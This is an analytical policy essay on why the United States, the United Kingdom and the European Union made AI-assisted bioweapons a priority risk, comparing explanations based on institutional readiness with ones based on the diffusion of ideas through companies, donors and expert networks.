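# How the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union took up AI biological risk

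## AI biological risk as a matter for governments

AI biological risk is the chance that artificial intelligence will help people create, obtain or use biological agents, meaning viruses, bacteria and toxins that can sicken or kill. Governments began treating it as a separate problem in 2023, in the months after ChatGPT made chatbots popular. Since then the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all ranked it high among the dangers of advanced AI. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, raised it in the service's annual threat speech. He said MI5 had already caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance, but he gave the greatest weight to bioweapons, a misuse "not yet realised".

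McCallum worried both that AI might give people with little skill abilities they never had and that it might generate pathogens nobody has seen before, LBC reported in *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. Specialists have divided the subject in much the same way since 2023, when the Oxford researcher Jonas Sandbrink, in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished the risks of chatbots from the risks of what he named biological design tools.

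Chatbots run on large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, including scientific papers. Unlike a search engine, which returns a list of pages, a chatbot can combine many sources, explain them to a beginner and bring up things the beginner did not know to ask about. Sandbrink worries that this lets more people gain abilities that already exist. He gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and written protocols, but he could not turn a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax into a dangerous one. Sandbrink thinks an AI assistant that helped with troubleshooting might have enabled him to do it. This is speculation, and Sandbrink acknowledges that the cult failed for other reasons too.

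A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as protein structures or DNA sequences, and predicts how a molecule will behave or proposes a new one. Drug researchers use these tools every day. Users need to know what to ask for and how to test the results, so the concern is that the tools might increase the harm that skilled groups, including states, could cause. Sandbrink notes that the United States never included its 1960s bioweapons in its war plans, partly because they might have harmed friendly troops. More predictable weapons could tempt a government that would otherwise avoid them.

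A committee of the US National Academies found in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. That finding is now partly out of date. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares report in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) that researchers have since used AI models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and that 16 of them worked in the laboratory. But the researchers started from a small, well-studied natural phage, and Chan and colleagues know of no published case in which anyone has used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed it by experiment.

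### From an answer on a screen to a weapon

A biological design does no damage until somebody produces the organism or toxin, whereas a deepfake can do damage as soon as it exists on a computer. The National Academies committee called this gap between design and product the digital–physical divide. AI-generated designs may also fail. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, points out that someone has to make and evaluate a design before anyone knows whether it has any use beyond the model's prediction.

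Even with a chatbot's help, would-be attackers need materials, equipment, time and tacit knowledge, the part of a craft that people seldom write down. Sandbrink separates several kinds of tacit knowledge. One is physical skill, such as the muscle memory of using a pipette, which a chatbot can do little to provide. Another consists of small adjustments to a procedure that a colleague could explain but no manual mentions, and a third is spread across specialists in different fields. An AI assistant might well supply part of these last two. Chan and colleagues interpret the trials to date as showing that AI helps mainly with digital tasks and much less with physical ones.

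Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. Under synthesis screening, a supplier checks who is ordering and what sequence they want. Governments favor this measure because it works at the point where a design becomes a physical thing, whichever AI model the customer used. A known weakness is that screeners have largely looked for sequences that resemble those already on record as dangerous, and design tools can produce sequences that bear little resemblance to any on record.

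The divide may not stay as wide as it is. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes laboratories that customers can hire and run remotely, with machines doing a growing share of the bench work. At a Washington roundtable that the Federation of American Scientists wrote up in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), participants warned that impressive text may not translate into real ability, but also that today's bottlenecks may not last.

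### Uplift, readiness, legibility and prominence

Officials who want to know whether an AI system adds to the risk of biological weapons ask about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the internet and other existing tools alone. If beginners complete 30 of 100 steps with a search engine and 34 with a chatbot, the uplift is four steps. In an early classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and identified four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. As Sandbrink points out, no comparison group tried the same task with only the internet, so the exercise could not measure uplift.

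Some definitions of uplift do not compare AI with other sources of help. Chan and colleagues define it as the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise, which would include help that a patient reader could have found in a library. They distinguish more carefully than most between the actors who might gain. A lone attacker mainly gains information and still has to do the physical work. An organised group can pool skills and turn information into action. State programmes start from a high base and may gain little in relative terms, but a small gain may matter more because they have the specialists and equipment to use it. A counter-terrorism police force and a defence ministry could therefore reasonably disagree about how worrying the same test result is.

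Institutional readiness means the staff, laboratories, budgets, legal duties and experts cleared to handle state secrets that a government already had for biological threats in 2022. Governments have built a good deal since then, but what they built in response to AI cannot explain why they responded. For example, MI5 launched its AI Threat Assessment Centre in 2026, as CNA reported in *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, so it does not count as readiness.

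Legibility is how easily an institution can describe a problem in the categories, measures and routines it already has. A city roads department, for example, may have a form for reporting potholes. Residents enter the street and the size of the hole, a clerk assigns a crew, and the department reports each year how many holes it filled. If a resident writes that her neighbours have stopped going out after dark, her problem may be worse, but the form has no place for it, no crew is responsible for it, and it will not appear in the annual figures.

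The idea comes from the American political scientist James Scott, whose *Seeing Like a State* (1998) began as an attempt to explain why states so often treat people who move around as enemies. He came to think that the premodern state was partly blind, because its officials did not know who their subjects were, what they owned or how much their fields yielded. Permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers gave officials a common grid for recording this information. In a 2010 essay for the web magazine Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above*, Scott illustrated the grid's use with a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several nearby towns have a Durham Road too, so an ambulance dispatcher needs the name "Route 77". But a grid also hides whatever it leaves out. French officials once taxed houses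 by their doors and windows, and peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, which did lasting harm to their health.

Governments already had categories that fit AI biological risk, unlike the states Scott wrote about, which invented categories in order to see. Defence and security officials had long grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one heading, CBRN, and governments kept lists of dangerous organisms with rules attached. McCallum's speech illustrates the difference this might make. In discussing chatbots and terrorists, he could refer to some 25 years in which such groups had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons and found them hard to get. In discussing AI systems that might out-think people, he said that human history offered no experience of such a thing. The speech is only an illustration, since McCallum may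 rank bioweapons first among misuses simply because he judges them the most dangerous.

Some biological risks are also easier for officials to specify than others. A list can include anthrax but not an organism that nobody has designed yet, and Sandbrink expected design tools to strain the export controls and DNA checks that depend on lists of known agents or resemblance to them. If officials do focus on risks that their forms can record, they would probably find a novice with a chatbot and a known pathogen easier to handle than a skilled group with a design tool.

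The last term, prominence, means how large a place a risk has in a government's documents, spending, staffing, testing and law, compared with other AI risks. A risk can be prominent in some of these areas and not in others. In the United States, the White House has written about biological misuse repeatedly, but the Congressional Research Service finds no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity, and no enforceable legal penalties outside a programme that covers certain listed agents and toxins. Prominence does not measure how large the danger is.

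### The puzzle

The United States had spent the two decades since the anthrax letters of 2001 building a large biodefence system to prevent, detect and respond to biological attack. The United Kingdom had a much smaller one, and the European Union left most of the work to its member states. Despite these differences, all three took up AI biological risk between 2023 and 2025. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that called for evaluations of whether AI could make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons easier to develop. In November 2023 the UK hosted a summit at Bletchley Park whose participants expressed particular concern about AI risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. EU lawmakers included CBRN risks in the preamble to the AI Act of 2024, and the code of practice that the European Commission published under it in July 2025 lists them among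 four risks for developers of the most capable models to assess.

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union differ little in whether they have named AI biological risk. If officials mainly notice risks they already have procedures for, we would expect the best-equipped government to have acted earlier and more forcefully than the others. The three are also similar in at least one remedy. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses American policy on screening DNA orders alongside parallel initiatives in the UK and the EU.

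Several explanations are possible. Perhaps a government needs only modest readiness to recognize a risk, and any further readiness affects what it does rather than which risks it names. Officials may have borrowed the category from one another, or from experts and companies who brought it from one capital to another. Or they may have been persuaded by the danger itself. Pannu and colleagues argue for putting pandemic-scale harms first because there may be little chance to stop them once they begin, and a civil servant can understand that argument without a laboratory.

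Severity alone cannot explain why governments put AI biological risk first, because the harm was a possibility, while other AI harms were already happening. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images as well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common they are. It is less definite about biology, reporting that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Failing to rule out a risk is weak grounds for putting it first, unless officials had other reasons to take it seriously.

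### Timeline, 2022 to November 2026

American entries outnumber the rest, partly because the White House has rewritten its rules so often.

- 2022: Researchers show that a drug-discovery model can also propose toxic molecules by the thousand.
- October 2023: President Biden's executive order on AI calls for evaluations of CBRN risk.
- November 2023: Governments at the Bletchley Park summit ask for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI.
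- January 2024: The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a creation of the US Congress, publishes a white paper on the risks of combining AI and biology.
- April 2024: The White House issues a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- 2025: Several AI companies release models with added safeguards against biological misuse.
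- July 2025: The European Commission publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- July 2026: The White House issues a policy to stop high-risk life sciences research.
- 13 October 2026: MI5's director general announces the AI Threat Assessment Centre.
- 5 November 2026: The White House requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers.

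## The case that existing institutions and legal powers decided the matter

The readiness explanation holds that AI biological risk became so prominent mainly because governments already had the means to work on it. Suppose that in 2022 a government already had a list of dangerous pathogens, a laboratory where cleared scientists studied them, and an official who reported each year on who might turn them into weapons. When chatbots arrived, that official could add a paragraph on AI to her annual report, send the laboratory a familiar kind of request and charge the work to an existing budget. A colleague who worried that people would come to rely on AI for their opinions had no such list or laboratory, and nobody to send a request to.

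In this explanation, threat lists and laboratories let officials recognise the AI version of an old danger, routines make it someone's job, and budgets and legal duties keep the work going after news coverage fades. The individual steps come from writers on other subjects, mostly taxes and missiles, and the explanation as a whole is a reconstruction from their work.

### From a list of pathogens to a budget line

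The argument starts with Scott's idea of legibility. *About this Issue*, the Cato Unbound editors' introduction to his 2010 essay, describes legibility as scarce and costly. Governments that kept lists of dangerous agents had done the work of making biology legible long before people worried about chatbots, but for many other AI harms they would have had to start that work in 2023.

There is some evidence from taxation that legibility leads to action. *No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, 2023) combined statistics from many countries with histories of Argentina and Chile, and found that states with accurate information about their people, territory and economy raised revenue more effectively. Taxation is a favourable case, because a treasury that learns who owns what can collect more money the next year, while a biodefence office gains no revenue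 from learning something alarming about a chatbot.

Organisation theory explains how governments turn a recognised problem into a task. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), the political scientist Graham Allison proposed explaining government action as the output of large organisations that follow standing procedures, instead of treating a government as one person and asking what it wanted. He wrote that "governments perceive problems as organizations feel pinched". Organisations prepare for a few standard scenarios, and when something new happens they look for a response close to what they already do. The US Tactical Air Command, for example, designed planes and trained pilots to fight enemy aircraft, and barely adjusted when the war in Vietnam called for support to ground troops. If Allison is right, a biodefence official who reads about chatbots will think first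 of the terrorists she already plans for, whether or not terrorism is the most likely way for AI to do harm.

The last link is money. Allison observed that budgets start from last year's figure and move in small steps, and that organisations continue programmes after the costs exceed the benefits. They also judge their own health by the size of their staff and budgets. The US Air Force protested against President Kennedy's first budget because the service's share of defence spending had fallen, even though its funding had risen by about 4 percent. A biodefence agency that behaved the same way would welcome AI as a new justification for its existing budget. Its leaders might still not get the work they wanted. In 1940 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, asked for a branch of army intelligence that would evaluate information. By the end of 1941 the staff had grown, but most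 of the new people had gone into the existing espionage programme.

Allison called these propositions tendencies, which hold "more or less". Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of his models and concluded that the models needed "substantial reformulation". Allison also allowed that organisations change sharply after an undeniable failure. The governments of 2022 had just come through a pandemic, so their routines may have been less settled than the chain assumes.

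Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies the idea of legibility to AI. Dai argues that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow a system's release while problems they understand remain unsolved, but may well allow it despite unsolved problems they do not understand. Solving the well-understood problems could therefore speed up release and leave less time to work on the others. One reader replied that the essay had made them care slightly less about guarding against AI-related CBRN threats, which they evidently considered well understood.

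Dai means problems that a person can grasp, whereas the readiness explanation is about what an agency can record and assign. The difference matters because several readers doubted that understanding leads to action. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". A defender of the readiness explanation could agree, and add that officials act on what they understand when they have a laboratory, a budget and a legal duty.

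The evidence that fits the chain least well comes from biodefence itself. Smith (2014), in *American Biodefense*, asks why the US military neglected defence against biological weapons from the Second World War onwards, and why the health department came to provide most of the billions that the United States spent on the problem after 2001. The armed forces had money, people and a plain reason to care. Smith blames their frame of reference, the ideas an organisation uses to solve problems, which centred on bullets, bombs and missiles. In a blog entry on the book, The Page 99 Test's *Frank L. Smith III's American Biodefense* (2014), he recalls that the military planned to vaccinate its entire force, then only troops in the Persian Gulf and Korea, and finally only those in the Gulf.

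The Australian Institute of International Affairs' review *American Biodefense* lists, among the signs of the military's indifference, its habit of lumping biological threats together with others under vague acronyms. This gives reason to doubt that the heading "CBRN" helped, since a problem can be put under a heading and then neglected. The health department, which approached biodefence as a biomedical problem of research, surveillance, stockpiles and response, did act. So it may matter more which organisation gets the AI question than how much biodefence a government has in total.

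### Size, concentration and closeness

Readiness could mean at least three things, and they point to different governments.

The simplest institutional explanation is the size of a government's biodefence system. A government with more biodefence staff, laboratories and money has more people who might notice AI biological risk and more who gain from keeping it on the agenda. But the United States also has large cyber and nuclear establishments, which by the same logic would press their own versions of the AI threat. A big biodefence system should raise biology's rank among AI risks only if it is big compared with the cyber and nuclear ones.

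Concentration means how few bodies hold a country's biological expertise. Allison calls organisations blunt instruments, and thinks a project that needs several of them to act together precisely is unlikely to succeed. When one or two bodies hold the expertise, their heads can settle a policy between them, but when it is divided among health, defence, agriculture and homeland security departments, as in the United States, each department will tend to do its part in its own way. Britain's smaller system may well be more concentrated, though a small system can be scattered too. Scattered expertise also means there are more offices in which somebody might spot a new danger. Concentration should therefore affect how quickly a government acts more than whether it notices the danger.

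Closeness here means how well connected the people who test AI models are to the people who understand biological weapons. The testers work at the AI Security Institute in Britain, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the European Commission's AI Office. The two groups might be connected through shared staff, the right security clearances or a standing agreement to exchange information.

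Allison's account of the Cuban missile crisis shows how distance can keep information from the people who need it. On 12 September 1962 an American agent in Cuba saw the rear of a strategic missile. His report reached CIA headquarters on 21 September, two days after the intelligence chiefs had met to consider Cuba. That month they estimated that the Soviet Union would not place offensive missiles on the island. Similarly, a defence laboratory might know which chatbot answers would help a weapon-maker, while the testers do not because they work in another department and lack clearance.

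Closeness between testers and biologists is also the easiest of the three to mistake for a cause when it is an effect. All the testing bodies date from 2023 or later, and a government that already feared AI-assisted bioweapons might have deliberately put its testers next to its biologists. Closeness would then be a result of the risk's prominence. Only older links, such as scientists already on loan between the relevant departments in 2022, count as readiness.

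### What the law allows

The legal version of the argument concerns what officials may do about the risk once they have noticed it. Kruck and Weiss (2025), in *Disentangling Leviathan on its home turf*, observe that states sometimes provide security with their own capacities and sometimes rely on rules for companies and other outsiders. Legal powers narrow that choice. In the case of AI, a government that has its own weapons scientists and the right to use them can test models itself, while an authority that may only regulate will write rules.

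The European Union is the clearest case. *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (Mügge, 2023), published while the AI Act was still a proposal, explained that EU institutions rely on regulation because member states have been reluctant to give them money or military resources. The treaties leave national security to the member states but let the Union regulate products in its single market, so a Commission official who wants to act on bioweapons has to do so through duties on the companies that sell AI models. British ministers can set up and fund a testing institute without a new statute, then ask companies for access. An American president can direct federal agencies and attach conditions to federal money, but needs Congress to impose a general duty on companies.

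The American record fits this explanation quite well. The United States has the largest biodefence system of the three, yet *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, describes American governance of AI and biology as "fragmented and slow". It finds that safeguards are mostly voluntary and that no comprehensive federal regime exists for reviewing models before release. As Allison would have expected, the paper would give much of the remedy to existing bodies. CAISI or its parent agency would set technical standards, and an outbreak-warning system would draw on data that public health authorities already collect. But the paper also proposes a licensing regime for sensitive laboratory equipment and a market of private auditors, so existing institutions do not limit what reformers can imagine.

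There are two good objections to the legal variant. Genschel and Jachtenfuchs, in *The security state in Europe* (2023), argue that regulators depend on resources and political authority that only a conventional state can provide. If so, the effectiveness of European rules on biological misuse depends on national laboratories and intelligence services, and the legal variant becomes partly a claim about capacity. Mügge's work suggests the second objection. He points out that no technology is a security matter by nature, and that politicians and experts fight over whether to treat it as one. Officials who can relabel a risk can bring it under powers they already have, so the law may limit how they classify a risk more than what they do about it. He also warns that regulators in such a fast-moving field cannot judge how much outside expertise they need. A rule about bioweapons might then reflect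 what companies told the regulator.

### What each version predicts

In the table, capacity means biodefence staff, laboratories and budgets.

| Version | Order of the three | Timing | Form | If capacity falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | United States, then United Kingdom, then European Union | Earliest in the United States, with gaps that match the gaps in capacity | More of what biodefence bodies already do, such as research grants and stockpiles | Gradual decline, a budget cycle or more behind the cut |
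| Concentration | Probably the United Kingdom first; European Union last | Fast in Britain; American agencies start at different times | One British programme under a lead body; overlapping American ones | Sudden drop if the cut hits the lead body; patchy losses in a scattered system |
| Closeness | Whichever government had the strongest links between its biologists and its AI officials before 2023 | A jump when the testing body opens | Tests of AI models for biological abilities | Testing shrinks when the specialists leave, even if other biodefence money holds |
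| Legal powers | None | Months for executive orders and new institutes, years for legislation | American orders and funding conditions; British testing by agreement; European duties on companies | Rules stay in force, but enforcement may weaken |

The size version would fail if Britain gave biology as much weight among AI risks as the United States did, or if biology kept its place in American policy long after the staff cuts that began in 2025. Defenders of the size version could use Allison's point about programmes outliving their usefulness to excuse any delay between the cuts and a change in policy, so they ought to say beforehand how long a delay they would accept, and two budget years seems generous.

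The concentration explanation would be in doubt if the scattered American agencies produced a single policy as quickly as Britain did, or if Britain's expertise turned out to be just as scattered. The closeness explanation would be weaker if a testing body with few links to weapons scientists before 2023 still made biology its top priority. The order of events in the United States already counts against it, because President Biden's executive order called for CBRN evaluations in October 2023, before the American testing body existed. Closeness could still explain why biology stayed on the American agenda, but it cannot easily explain how it got there.

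A government would refute the legal variant by taking up the risk in a form its powers did not allow, or by changing the form while its powers stayed the same. The European Commission would do so if it opened its own classified weapons laboratory. The American case already poses a problem for the legal variant, because the White House has rewritten its rules several times since 2023 under mostly the same statutes. The law may explain which forms a president could choose, but it does not explain his choice.

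A defender who could pick a version of the capacity explanation after seeing the results could explain American leadership by size or British leadership by concentration. High prominence in the European Union would count against all three versions, because the Union comes last on size and concentration and, as an institution, had little biological expertise to bring close to anybody. A defender could reply that French or German laboratories should count as European capacity, but they would then have to count in every comparison, including those where they make Europe look better prepared than Britain.

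A defender of this explanation could also argue that readiness works as a threshold, and that a modest amount is enough. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union would probably all pass, so comparing them could not show whether readiness mattered. Comparing different risks would still test the explanation. No government had an agency, a list or a laboratory for AI systems that escape human control. If the same governments took up that risk as quickly and as seriously as biological risk, existing institutions cannot have decided the matter.

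## The case that politicians, companies and expert networks spread the concern

The diffusion explanation emphasizes contact between governments and with outsiders, rather than each government's own readiness. It holds that a fairly small set of company executives, researchers and donors brought the concern about AI-assisted bioweapons to Washington, London and Brussels. On this account, officials took it up because of whom they met and what they read, and much less because of their own laboratories and budgets.

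Britain's change of policy in 2023 fits the idea that politicians, companies and expert networks spread the concern. The government's 2022 AI policy paper promised a "pro-innovation" approach, and according to *From Principles to Rules* (2024), its focus shifted to the most advanced systems in early 2023. Britain could hardly have rebuilt its biodefence in those few months, but its ministers did make new contacts. Perrigo (2025) reports in *Ground zero for AI safety* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak at Downing Street in May 2023. The shift had already begun by then, so the meeting is better evidence that the companies had access to the prime minister than that they caused the shift.

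### How ideas reach governments

The American political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in health and transport policy in the 1970s to learn why some subjects get officials' attention and others do not. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he concluded that problems, proposals and political moods develop more or less independently, and that a subject moves up the agenda when someone joins them during a brief "policy window". He called the people who join them "policy entrepreneurs". They put time, reputation and sometimes money into a proposal, and often have it ready before a suitable problem appears. For AI, the window would be the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the entrepreneur would be anyone who proposed testing chatbots for dangerous knowledge.

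Peter Haas, who studied international environmental agreements, defined an epistemic community in 1992 as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy project. Politicians turn to such networks when they are uncertain. Haas found that the strongest supporters of a plan to clean up the Mediterranean were governments in which ecologists had gained official posts. If AI policy worked the same way, the more people governments hired from the network, the more they would have taken up biological risk.

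Policy diffusion occurs when one government's decision makes another's more likely. A government may learn from how a policy worked elsewhere, compete with a rival, give in to pressure or copy. In 2023 there were no results from government testing of AI models to learn from, so copying and competition are the more likely explanations. Diffusion also makes countries harder to compare. In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton objected to a study of marriage customs because the societies in it might have borrowed from one another, which would mean the researcher had counted the same evidence more than once. If Brussels copied Washington, then the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union are closer to one independent case than to three.

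### Amodei's testimony and a list that travelled

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known early statement of the concern in his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), prepared for a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing that July. He sorted the dangers of AI by when they would arrive. Bias, privacy, copyright and misinformation were already problems. Within two to three years, he wrote, AI systems might be good enough at science for people to misuse them to cause large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". The most distant danger was systems that escape human control. Amodei asked the senators to concentrate on the danger two to three years away.

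Amodei's evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. They examined whether chatbots could supply steps in weapon production that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The chatbots supplied some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably", and Amodei extrapolated from this to a substantial risk that later systems would supply all of them. He gave the senators only a coarse summary and offered private briefings for more, so they had to take both the findings and the extrapolation largely on trust. Anthropic had already briefed a number of US officials, and Amodei wrote that all of them found the results disquieting. Senators from both parties expressed alarm, according to *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023), a Reuters report carried by TRT World.

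Like one of Kingdon's entrepreneurs, Amodei presented a proposal as well as a problem. He wanted companies to have to pass safety tests before releasing new models, starting with tests for biological and other national security risks because he considered these both severe and imminent. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, oversee the tests. Three months later, Biden's executive order called for CBRN evaluations, and the government then set up its testing institute inside NIST. Amodei may not have caused either decision. NIST was already writing guidance on AI risks, and Amodei pointed out that Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March.

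Amodei also explained why he did not lead with loss of control. He thought the long-term risks were at least potentially real but "hard to approach from a policy perspective" because they were abstract and distant, and he suggested working first on nearer risks as practice. He carried the concern to officials, as the diffusion explanation requires, but he chose which risks to emphasize partly by what Congress could handle. Biological risk was easier to understand, and this influenced his message before it reached any official.

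The wording of official documents is better evidence of copying. On 21 July 2023, a few days before the hearing, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to test their models for a list of dangers. The list began with biological, chemical and radiological risks, described as ways AI can lower "barriers to entry" for developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons. Next came offensive hacking, then the use of tools and control of physical systems, and then models that copy themselves. That October, the G7 group of rich democracies adopted a code of conduct for AI developers with much the same list. The preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 also includes the list, in the same order and with the phrase about barriers to entry, and attributes it to "international approaches".

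European officials working from their own assessment of bioweapons would hardly have used the same phrases in the same order. Copying is by far the simplest explanation, at least for the sentence in the preamble. But officials can copy a sentence into a preamble without giving the subject any staff or money.

### Company thresholds

The companies' safety frameworks spread the idea further. These are published policies in which a company names the abilities that would oblige it to add safeguards to a model. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, with bioweapons as a recurring example of the catastrophic misuse that would call for much tighter security. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, and both included biology. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group of companies promised to write such policies. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier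 LLMs* (2026) places these "if-then" commitments in a sequence that continues with legislation. California's SB-53 requires AI developers to disclose their safety practices and counts help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a catastrophic risk.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the companies' current wording on biology. Anthropic's April 2026 version has one threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. The companies' wording overlaps more for the lower threshold than for the higher one. They may have borrowed from one another, but known weapons are also easier to describe, so companies working separately would probably have used some of the same wording anyway.

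The thresholds are also less fixed than they look. Anthropic used to specify in advance which test results would mean that a model had crossed one, but its current policy does not. The company has also indicated that it will probably revise its wording, because a very literal reading does not match the risks it has in mind. A government that borrowed the category from the companies would have got a name and a general idea of the danger, but would still have had to decide how much help from a model was too much.

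Companies have not always pushed for regulation. According to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, played key roles in persuading President Trump not to sign an AI executive order in May 2026. Companies that disagree about rules for AI are unlikely to have given governments a single message, so the diffusion explanation has to be about particular companies and the researchers close to them.

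### Donors and fellows

The argument about money centres on Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has supported many causes associated with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have long worried about pandemics and advanced AI. In October 2023, Politico reported that the foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

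*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the three closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had such a fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the hearing for which Amodei wrote his testimony. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the defence, state and homeland security departments. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules that would bind AI companies now.

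The fellows in Congress came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes Horizon's purpose as supplying technical knowledge that policymakers lack. Most of its fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, which would suit an effort to bring AI biological risk into government but would also suit a charity concerned with emerging technology. The sums were modest by Washington's standards. By Lazzaro's count, five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

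RAND is a more direct link to policy. Politico later reported, as VentureBeat relates in *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, that RAND researchers had strongly influenced the requirements in Biden's executive order and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Matheny and his colleague Jeff Alstott had worked in the Biden White House before joining RAND. But Matheny had also directed the US intelligence community's research agency, so a defender of the readiness explanation could claim him as a product of the American security establishment, and his two backgrounds seem hard to separate.

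The clearest documentary evidence concerns a different policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes, from records released under the Freedom of Information Act, how Matheny, while at the White House, hired Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Matheny had founded the centre, and Open Philanthropy gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz cited arrangements of this kind when he complained that AI companies were shaping federal policy from the inside to keep out competitors.

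Buchanan replied that he had complied with every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The records support him on one point, since they show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary each month. His best-known achievement was restricting exports of advanced chips to China, so the records reveal little about biology. The newspaper conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them. Fellows and grants may therefore have given people who already held a view more influence without changing anyone's mind.

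The route into government has outlasted the Biden administration. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) introduces new fellows whose subjects include stronger biosecurity protections. The federation calls its programme a "policy entrepreneurship" fellowship, using Kingdon's term.

### The people who moved

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) names two prominent recruits to the American and British testing bodies. Paul Christiano had pioneered a method of training chatbots on human feedback, and Geoffrey Irving had worked on techniques for supervising very capable systems. Christiano's career is the usual example of how small this world is. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) reported that he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he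 then worked. By 2023 he was on the British government's AI taskforce, and his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, was a partner for the Bletchley summit. Amodei had told the Senate that the centre was developing tests for AI systems that escape control.

These connections are close, but neither Christiano nor Irving was a biologist, and both were known for work on keeping AI under human control. If hiring explained which risks governments put first, hiring them should have made loss of control at least as prominent as bioweapons.

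The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, is more likely to have carried the biological concern into the British government. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk* (Smith, Rose and colleagues), four of its staff argued that ministers had begun to deal with chatbots and should now turn to biological design tools. They asked the AI Safety Institute to monitor the tools through regular reviews of the scientific literature, because they did not think testing each one was practical. They also wanted public money for research on safeguards, and voluntary guidelines for developers. They thought nobody yet understood the risks well enough to design regulation. Ministers' response is one way to check the centre's influence, because outside experts who set the agenda should have been able to shift ministers' attention from chatbots to design tools.

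Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, is the clearest personal link to the European Union. He testified at the same Senate hearing as Amodei and later chaired the International AI Safety Report, which governments had requested at Bletchley and for which the British institute supplied the secretariat. In 2024 the European Commission appointed him to chair one of the four groups that drafted its code of practice. His vice-chairs were Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the safety report, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped to found the British institute, so similar treatment of biology in the report and the code would not be surprising. But the report's first edition appeared in 2024, after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, so it could only have influenced how European policy developed afterwards.

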